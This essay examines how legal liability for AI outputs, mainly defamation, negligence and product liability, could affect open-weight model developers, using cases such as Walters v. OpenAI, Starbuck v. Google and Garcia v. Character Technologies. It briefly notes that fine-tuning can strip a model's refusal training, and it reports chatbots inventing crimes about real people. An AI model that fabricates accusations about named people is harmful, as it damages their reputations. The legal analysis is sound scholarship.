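# How liability for AI outputs could change who releases open-weight models

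## Open-weight models and who can be sued for what they produce

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Outsiders can use a closed model only through servers belonging to its developer or the developer's partners. Both kinds write text, give advice and carry out tasks for users, and both sometimes cause harm, as when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person or recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Output liability is legal responsibility for such harm. It does not include responsibility for how a developer trained the model, for instance on copyrighted books.

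Several organisations often stand between the developer of an open-weight model and the person harmed, and the developer has little control over the weights after publishing them. A law that makes developers pay for harm may lead them to build safer models. It may also lead some to stop publishing weights or leave the business, so that only large companies remain.

### Weights and how people get access to them

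A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small amount of code that uses them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. To answer a question, a computer puts the question through a long series of calculations with the weights and produces the reply one token at a time. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model without the training data or a connection to the developer.

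Customers of a closed model never receive its weights. They send questions to the developer's servers through a website, an app or an API (a connection between one company's software and another's), and get back only the answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws the same distinction between open weights and API access. It also distinguishes open weights from fully open-source software, which would normally come with more of the materials behind the model.

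Many developers offer both routes. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026. By 5 November it had put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

A model's size determines who can practically run it after downloading it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each were compressed to four bits, so running it requires data-centre equipment. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 gigabytes at the same compression and runs on an ordinary laptop. Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, trace how llama.cpp, a free program first written in 2023, made running models on laptops practical. Popular desktop tools such as Ollama and LM Studio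 now rely on llama.cpp.

### What a developer gives up on release

A company that runs a closed model can log what users ask and what the model answers. If someone appears to be using the model to plan a fraud, staff can close the account. If the model gives bad advice about mixing medicines, the company can correct it on its servers, and every user has the corrected version the next day.

A developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. The copy doesn't have to send anything back, so there may be no log to search for warning signs or to produce in court after an accident. The developer has no account to close and can't make anyone install a better version. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. If Hugging Face took the model's page down, downloads from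 that page would stop, but existing copies would keep working.

Developers also build safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can undo that training. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough. Closed models have the same weakness when their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In an experiment that Gomes also cites, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough through OpenAI's API. But this fine-tuning runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can inspect the job and refuse it.

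Nearly all the care that an open-weight developer can take over downloaded copies has to come before release. Moonshot, for example, removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The removal lowered the score, but only by a small part of the new model's gain over Kimi K3.

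Some control can remain after a model's weights are released. Moonshot can still log how customers use its own API and cut them off. Few people own a machine that can run K3.1 Pro, so many of those who use it elsewhere will probably go through a hosting company, which can also keep logs and close accounts. Nobody can do this when someone runs a small model on a private laptop.

### One model through the supply chain

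Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with a separate developer and modifier. Moonshot is the developer because it trained K3 and released the weights. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools to law firms, is a modifier, meaning someone other than the developer who fine-tunes or otherwise alters a released model. Harvey trained K3 further on legal material and in August 2026 announced the result as Harvey Tenet, its first in-house model, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026). The work took two months and about 150 Nvidia B300 chips, according to *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

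A host stores weights for download or runs a model for others. Hugging Face stores weights for much of the industry, and firms such as Fireworks AI in California run open-weight models for paying customers. A deployer is a business or person that uses a model in a product or service. Harvey is a modifier, and it is also a deployer because it sells a product that contains Tenet. A law firm that relies on Tenet in its work for clients is a deployer too, and the lawyer who types the question is the user.

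Suppose Tenet gives the lawyer the wrong filing deadline, the lawyer relies on it, and a client loses the right to sue. The client can readily bring a claim against the law firm. A claim against Harvey or Moonshot is harder, because the mistake may come from Harvey's legal training or may already have been in K3. If Harvey runs Tenet on servers it chose, Moonshot also never had a chance to see the lawyer's question.

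The person harmed may not know that a developer further up the chain exists. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). A Cursor employee then said that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the Kimi base and that Cursor had done the rest. Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Moonshot had therefore developed the base model, Fireworks hosted it, and Cursor modified and deployed it, but at first the public knew only about Cursor.

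### Four kinds of legal claim

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm. A patient who is harmed by taking ten times the right dose on a health chatbot's advice may have a negligence claim if the company had seen the same error in testing and launched the chatbot anyway.

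Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. Courts have long applied this rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. If a legislature extended it to AI agents, and a shop's agent deleted customer records when asked to tidy files, the developer would owe damages even if its testing had been the best in the industry.

Product liability makes the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. An example would be a home-repair assistant that tells its user to work on a live circuit and gives no warning. Lawyers often call product liability a form of strict liability, but in design and warning cases American courts usually apply a test close to negligence, such as whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Legal systems differ on whether a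 model counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and Gomes interprets it as applying to deployers of modified models.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, made to someone else, that damages the person's reputation. A chatbot would produce such a statement if it falsely told a customer that a named local accountant had gone to prison for embezzlement. Under American law, the accountant would usually also have to prove some degree of fault. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was, which is an awkward test to apply to software.

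The choice among these rules matters a lot to anyone who publishes weights. In a negligence case, the court asks what the defendant could reasonably have done, so a developer that had no way to see or stop a particular use can say so in its defence. That defence helps little under strict liability.

### The open-weight ecosystem in late 2026

Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. In almost every month of 2026, their largest new model was bigger than any American one, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. K3.1 Pro is the largest of all, and it is close to strong closed models in some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other main Chinese developers are Alibaba (which makes the Qwen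 models), DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Z.ai. In the United States, Google and Meta publish weights, but the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD released the most new open models in 2026, more than 200 each. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters start from Chinese weights.

According to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), people downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face about 2.05 billion times in 2026 up to mid-August. Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million, as Rai (2026) also reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

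Download counts are a poor guide to who might cause harm. According to The AI Wire, models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. One of the most downloaded models, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, is an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for purposes such as search. It doesn't generate text, so its output couldn't defame anyone.

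Figures for actual use are more relevant. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests on to many different models. Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens there in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led for 29 weeks running, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily. OpenRouter's customers shop around among models, so its figures probably overstate use of the cheaper ones. On Vercel, a platform for building and running web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, as 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

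Developers that give their weights away mostly earn money from related products and services. People's Daily lists cloud services that run the model, platforms for AI agents, and fine-tuning for clients. Alibaba offers Qwen to businesses through its cloud division, and Nvidia and AMD use open models to show what their chips can do. Chinese developers still take in much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of the money from their models goes to other companies. Fireworks AI, which runs Chinese open-weight models for large companies among its services, has annualised revenue above $1 billion, according to an investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026). The company that profits most from a model, and could best afford to pay damages, may be a host that had no part in training it.

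Many people build on these weights. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as counting 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing every day. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that, of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% started from Chinese weights. Many of the people who modify open weights are volunteers, but some modified models come from substantial companies, such as Harvey or the Chinese display manufacturer BOE, which built a model for its factories on open weights. Qwen's own team published 54 of 28,531 conversions of Qwen into the file format that llama.cpp reads.

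The word "developer" covers just as wide a range. Hugging Face (2026) found that individuals and loose groups with no clear home country made the models behind about half of all downloads on its site. Alibaba, at the other end of the range, is larger than most companies that sell closed models.

### The question to be judged

The test for any proposed rule is whether it burdens open-weight and small developers more than incumbents, relative to the harm each can prevent. Incumbents here are large, established developers that can spread legal and compliance costs over large revenues. Open-weight and small developers are overlapping groups, and a rule can hurt one and spare the other. For example, a start-up with a closed model has little money for lawyers but keeps logs and can shut the model off, while Alibaba has plenty of money but can't control copies of Qwen that people have downloaded.

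The comparison with preventable harm is needed because a higher cost does not in itself make a rule bad. If a small developer could avert serious injuries with a week of testing, it may be right to hold it liable for skipping the tests. Closed and open-weight developers can both meet a duty to test before release, though the fixed part of the cost weighs more on the smaller firm. A closed developer can also meet a duty to detect dangerous use and stop it within a day if it has enough staff, but an open-weight developer could be sure of meeting that duty only by not publishing the weights.

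The assessment starts with the liability courts already impose, first for false statements and then for injuries and losses, including cases where someone has modified the model. It then estimates what this liability costs each kind of developer and checks the estimate against industries that went through expensive regulation or waves of lawsuits. Next, it considers three remedies: dividing liability along the supply chain, a safe harbour for those who meet stated conditions, and an exemption for open-weight models. Finally, it applies this analysis to two current bills.

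## Checking the law on false and defamatory outputs

A plaintiff in an American defamation case has to prove a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, publication to a third person, fault by the defendant, and harm. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, applies this ordinary test to language models, and judges have so far done the same. Of the six best-known American suits, OpenAI won one, Meta settled one, a judge sent one against Microsoft to private arbitration, and three against Google are still pending. No court has awarded damages in any of them. None of the rulings deals with a downloaded copy of a model, so anyone assessing an open-weight developer's liability has to reason from cases about services the defendant ran itself.

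### Would a reader take the output as fact?

In defamation suits over AI outputs, the parties argue about whether a reasonable reader would have believed the story. They seldom argue about whether it was false, because the model has usually made it up.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link he had provided. After Riehl tried several more times, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, and established within about 90 minutes that the story was false.

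Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* lists three separate grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had no evidence of fault, and he had suffered no damage.

The first ground could defeat many other claims. If general warnings about mistakes are enough to defeat a claim, "this litigation genre is moot", according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Google made a similar argument to a federal judge in Illinois, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). It said disclaimers stop ordinary users from reading AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, as fact.

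The plaintiff in that case is James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. He alleges that AI Overviews called him a murderer serving a life sentence. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of his claim to proceed. Google had pointed to its disclaimer, but Durkin found that the parties disputed whether one had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October.

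Google's broad argument is hard to accept. People use search summaries to find things out, and a newspaper could not escape liability by printing "may contain mistakes" under its title. The narrower reasoning in *Walters* is sounder, but it depends on the reader having been sceptical and having had the true document in front of him.

### Publication to someone else

For defamation, a statement must reach at least one person other than the plaintiff to count as published. People who hear that a chatbot's outputs include false claims about them tend to check by asking it themselves, but an answer that only they see doesn't meet this requirement.

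Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land. He relies on 22 outputs from between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal conviction. On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss any part of the claim.

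To show publication, Starbuck pointed to two people who had asked him about things they had read in Google's AI products. He also relied on an output stating that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the AI unreliable while asking the court to believe it. The number is probably invented too, because a language model's weights contain no count of the people who have used it. Adams accepted the allegation anyway, because at this stage a Delaware judge asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, which is a lower standard than federal courts apply.

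The case now moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Google's server records may show who received which output. If the same statements had come from copies of a model running on private laptops, Starbuck would have no central record to demand.

### Fault, notice and the First Amendment

A model has no state of mind, so the question of fault is about the people who run it. A private person who sues has to show at least negligence, and a public figure has to show actual malice, which means knowing the statement was false or being reckless about whether it was true.

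These minimums come from the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The Supreme Court set the rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it barred states from imposing defamation liability without fault even when the plaintiff is a private person. A legislature therefore could not make developers strictly liable for defamatory outputs, at least on matters of public concern. This limit depends on a model's output counting as speech, which is still an open question. In May 2025 the federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's words were speech.

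Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would sometimes invent facts. The Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, replied that accepting this argument would amount to strict liability, since no amount of care could then protect a developer. This reasoning helps open-weight developers a great deal, because publishing the weights is often all they have done.

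Another part of the ruling may hurt small developers. Cason compared OpenAI's conduct with what a reasonable publisher in its position would do, and OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce false outputs. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and will always meet it, while smaller developers may not. A start-up would also have to pay for its own expert, and such defence costs fall hardest on small firms.

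A complaint can affect whether a company is at fault for its chatbot's later answers. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts traditionally judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint shouldn't affect fault for a statement already published. But a chatbot generates a new answer for every user, so if it repeats a falsehood after the company receives a complaint, the company has published that new answer after being warned.

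Starbuck's case rests largely on this. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Adams, who had not seen the letters, ruled that they could have listed the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the products, who then did nothing. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that about particular individuals. He had also complained publicly in 2023 about statements by Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. Those statements serve only as evidence that Google knew of the problem, although Claims Journal reported the ruling as if he were suing over them.

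Keene, whom the court treats as a limited public figure, gives a similar account. He says that he complained in May 2025, that Google apologised privately, and that in June 2026 an Overview again said he had received a life sentence. Later Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former kingpin. Google can argue that his complaint about the life sentence did not alert it to these different claims.

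Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta would have tested the same theory. He alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and that Meta ignored repeated complaints. The parties settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias. The settlement shows that complaints can give a plaintiff bargaining power, but it sets no precedent.

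### Proving harm

Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him, and that alone would have defeated his case. Starbuck has met the harm requirement for now by describing his fear that someone might attack him or his family because of the false accusations. Adams held that emotional distress was enough even under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and courts do not presume damage.

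Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much stronger evidence of loss. PPC Land reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages.

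Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota courts because Google had moved it too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. The state court has not yet ruled on the merits. Wolf River alleges that ordinary customers read the statement, believed it and took their business elsewhere, so its claim has none of the weaknesses that defeated Walters. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will have to prove only negligence to recover its actual losses.

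### The German ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating certain claims about two local publishers, according to PPC Land. Google's AI Overviews had linked the publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The publishers had sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not respond adequately.

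The court treated the Overview as Google's own content and Google as a direct infringer, as Moody (2026) explains in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. A search engine normally has some protection because it points to other people's pages. Here, none of the linked pages contained the accusations, so the publishers had no other author to pursue. The judges also reasoned that only Google could correct the system, as Belanger (2026) reported in *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet*.

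The injunction covers specific statements and awards no damages, and German courts can order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding fault. The court's reasoning about control matters most for open weights. Google can comply by making changes on its own servers, but a developer could not comply with the same order for copies that others have downloaded. The court's reason for holding Google responsible would not apply to that developer either.

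### Gemma and what withdrawal could achieve

In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google about Gemma, its family of open-weight models. She said that when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation and supported it with links. According to Android Authority, the links led to error pages and unrelated articles. Google replied publicly that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and that it had never meant Gemma for that use. It then removed Gemma from AI Studio.

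Google had been running Gemma there on its own servers, so Google itself delivered every false answer. Removing the model ended that and took away the easiest way for casual users to access it.

It did not affect copies elsewhere. Blackburn made this point in a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She wrote that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications and could go on distributing variations of them.

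Blackburn also argued that the falsehood was avoidable, because Gemini, Google's main closed model, invented nothing when asked the same question. A plaintiff could use that as evidence of negligence, though it is better evidence about how Google ran AI Studio than about its release of the weights. Google can connect a model on its own servers to web search and check the answers before they appear, but someone running a small Gemma model on a laptop may have only the weights.

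Gemma also appears in Starbuck's complaint, and all 22 of his claims survive, including any that concern Gemma. But the ruling does not make a developer liable for what released weights produce on someone else's machine. Adams mentions Gemma only once, as a chatbot powered by Gemini, and then groups all the products together as "Google AI". She does not identify which outputs came from Gemma or whether any came from a downloaded copy. Starbuck can pursue those questions in discovery.

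### One false statement by three routes

Suppose a model falsely states that a named local accountant went to prison for embezzlement. She is a private person, so she needs to prove only negligence. The weights are the same in every case except the last, where they have had some extra training.

**A company's chatbot.** A customer asks the developer's own chatbot about the accountant and reads the false claim. The developer is the natural publisher because its servers generated and sent the answer. If the accountant complains, the developer has notice, and it can look for the cause in its records and block the claim the same day. If the chatbot repeats the claim a month later, she has a good argument that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

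The accountant's neighbour runs a downloaded copy of the model on his laptop and gets the same answer. If he passes it on, he has published it and may be liable. If he only reads it, the only possible publisher is the developer, which supplied the model's weights earlier and doesn't know what he asked. To hold the developer liable, the accountant would have to argue that releasing a model amounts to publishing whatever it later produces.

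Older law on control suggests that she would struggle. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court held that a bar owner could become the publisher of an insult on the washroom wall by leaving it there after learning of it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, limits this duty to property that the defendant possesses or controls, and the developer neither possesses nor controls the neighbour's laptop. She could still notify the developer of the falsehood. Courts have not tested whether each new download of the same file would then count as a publication made with knowledge of the falsehood.

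Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells a service that checks the backgrounds of accountants and lawyers. A client asks about one of them and receives a false claim. The start-up is the likely publisher because it runs the service and delivers the answer. It will also get the complaint, since its name is on the product, and it can add a filter or retrain the model. It may not know whether the error came from its own training or from the original weights. The original developer has no record of the exchange and may never hear of it. Even if it does, it can't change the start-up's system.

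Current defamation law therefore probably poses less risk to a developer that only releases weights than to one that runs a chatbot. Most of the risk falls on whoever operates the service, whether that is Google or a start-up with five employees. A court could change this by ruling that releasing a model's weights counts as publishing its outputs, which would make the developer liable for statements it could neither see nor correct.

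### Whether Section 230 protects any of them

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is the main reason Americans can't sue a social network over what its users post. It bars treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

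The words "in part" in Section 230 are the main obstacle for AI companies. When a model invents a criminal conviction, the company's system composed the accusation and no other person wrote it. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though the Court did not decide the point.

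Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite on the website Techdirt in 2023. She reasoned that the training text comes from outside authors and the prompt from the user, so other people supply everything that goes into an answer. Courts have protected automated editing before. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran two court listings together so that a man seemed to have been in court for indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim.

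Section 230 protection may depend on where the falsehood started. The argument for protection is reasonable if a model accurately summarises a newspaper's false story, because the newspaper supplied the defamatory part, but weak if the model made the story up, as in nearly all the cases so far. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's claim, possibly because it doubted the argument would succeed, although defendants also hold arguments back for tactical reasons.

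In the accountant's three cases, then, the company with the chatbot probably has no protection from liability for an invented conviction. The statute fits the downloaded copy badly, because its definition of an interactive computer service requires giving several users access to a server, which the neighbour's laptop does not do. The developer would do better to argue that it published nothing. The start-up can argue that another company supplied the model and therefore the falsehood, but the start-up's own service generated the sentence. A site such as Hugging Face that only stores the weights has the strongest claim to protection, because other people provide the files.

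### Which defences work for open weights

Disclaimers help an open-weight developer less than they helped OpenAI. The developer can put a warning in the licence and on the download page, but the start-up's client sees neither. Riehl had read OpenAI's warnings, and Adams wanted to know exactly which disclaimer had appeared to each user. A developer could require modifiers to show a warning in their products, but it would have little ability to check that they did.

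A filter for named people is a separate program that stops an answer if it contains a listed name. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT had described him as a convicted briber. Such a filter is crude because it also blocks true statements and answers about other people with the same name. It works even less well for open weights, because anyone can delete it and shipping it with the model could mean publishing a list of everyone who has complained. The developer could instead train the model not to make accusations against private people. That would protect the accountant before she complained, but fine-tuning can remove the training, and copies already downloaded would not have it.

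The developer can offer more evidence of the care it took before release. It can test how often the model invents crimes when asked about real and fictional people, publish the results, and record what it did to lower the rate. Cason credited this kind of evidence in *Walters*, and the developer can produce it without controlling copies of the model after release.

When a complaint arrives, the developer can fix its own chatbot or API, correct the next version of the weights, add a note to the download page, and tell the hosts and modifiers it knows about. Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies to set up a complaints procedure, because "Ignoring notice is a bad fact." Passing complaints on would help the people defamed, but it would also put each start-up that receives one on notice. A start-up that then left the falsehood in place would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

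## Tracing responsibility for injury and loss when a model has been modified

When a chatbot's advice puts someone in hospital, the court looks for a company that was careless or supplied a defective product, rather than for whoever published a false statement, as it would in a defamation case. It may have to consider the model's developer as well as the company that ran the chatbot, because the error may already have been in the weights when the developer released them. No injury suit so far appears to have targeted the developer of an open-weight model that another company deployed. American judges will have to reason from old cases about altered machines and parts bought from suppliers, while European judges will have new legislation that expressly covers software.

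### Duty, breach and causation

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and causation.

A duty is easy to establish when someone's activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wooden wheel on a new car collapsed and the driver was hurt. He had bought the car from a dealer, and another company had made the wheel, but New York's highest court held that Buick should have inspected the wheel. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on downloaded weights is in Buick's position, so it can't escape that duty by pointing out that someone else trained the model.

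The duty is much narrower when the loss is only financial or emotional. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, and under existing doctrine the customer can't sue the developer for negligence. The client who lost the right to sue because Harvey Tenet gave a wrong deadline would face the same obstacle in a claim against Moonshot. The law firm does owe that client a duty, because it agreed to represent the client.

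American judges often decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the precaution's cost, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. Suppose a test for dosing errors costs $50,000 and would lower the chance of a $10 million injury by one percentage point. The test would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, so the developer should run it. If the model has so few medical users that the test would lower the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, and the developer may reasonably skip it.

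Under negligence, courts can also count an activity's benefits to people who pay nothing for it, which Ramakrishnan regards as an important advantage over strict liability. This matters a great deal for open weights, because the developer collects only a small part of the weights' value to users.

Modifying a model mainly makes causation harder to establish. The plaintiff has to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness. A later act by someone else can break the chain of causation if it was unforeseeable, but foreseeable recklessness usually doesn't. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest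 had made reckless driving likely.

A few dozen examples are enough to fine-tune away a model's refusals, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable that someone would do so. But the plaintiff also has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. The developer could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did for cyberattacks, or tested a fine-tuned copy before release. If the only effective precaution was to keep the weights private, the court would have to weigh the injury against all the other uses people make of the model.

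A 2025 California statute that Ramakrishnan cites bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a developer can still argue that someone else's modification caused it.

### Defects and later alterations

American product liability law covers only harm caused by products, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If software is a service, the injured person has to prove negligence.

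Bad advice raises a further difficulty. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an illustrated guide to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A developer will compare its chatbot to the book. The injured person can answer that the guide gave every reader the same text, whereas a chatbot is a machine that composes advice for one person.

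Even if a model is a product, the plaintiff must still prove a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a corrupted file. Ramakrishnan doubts that this category fits even egregious model behaviour, since the weights are usually the ones the developer meant to ship. Most plaintiffs will therefore allege an inadequate warning or a defective design, often supporting the design claim by pointing to a safer alternative.

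Strict product liability also depends on commercial sale or distribution, so Ramakrishnan expects many open-source releases to fall outside it. A volunteer who uploads a model probably wouldn't face strict liability. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its cloud service looks more like a food company handing out free samples, which courts can treat as commercial distribution.

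Under the traditional American rule, a maker is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, which had sold the machine with a working gate. On that reasoning, a developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't responsible if someone else removes that training.

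The same court later limited the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim over a forklift with a detachable overhead guard proceed because the maker might have designed the forklift for use without the guard. An injured person would argue that open weights are similar, since developers publish them so that others can change them. *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) involved a teenager who lost his hand in a meat grinder without its guard. The court held that a maker may have to warn about foreseeable alterations even where *Robinson* defeats the design claim. A developer can easily add a sentence to the download page about what fine-tuning does to the safeguards, so it has little excuse for leaving one out. Other states give more weight to whether the maker could foresee the alteration, which would be worse for open-weight developers.

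### Suits over chatbots and deaths

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading American decision on chatbot injuries. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot, to which he had sent messages about suicide. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character.AI argued, among other things, that strict product liability covers tangible goods and not software. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case.

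Conway treated the app as a product only to the extent that the defect was in its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that this excluded claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The distinction helps open-weight developers, because a developer that only publishes weights supplies little that Conway would clearly call design, apart from the training itself. Failing to check users' ages, for example, is a defect in an app, but a file of weights has no sign-up page that could check them.

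Google's position in the case was the closest to that of an upstream developer. Conway let Garcia pursue product liability claims against it, according to Futurism. The theory was that Google had made the underlying model, a component of the app, and had taken a substantial part in integrating it. American law generally holds a component maker liable if the component itself was defective or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it. Moonshot took no part in integrating the copies of its models that strangers download, but a developer that helps a commercial partner adapt its weights would be more exposed to liability.

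The ruling has limited authority. Conway decided only that the case could continue. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, so no higher court will review the ruling.

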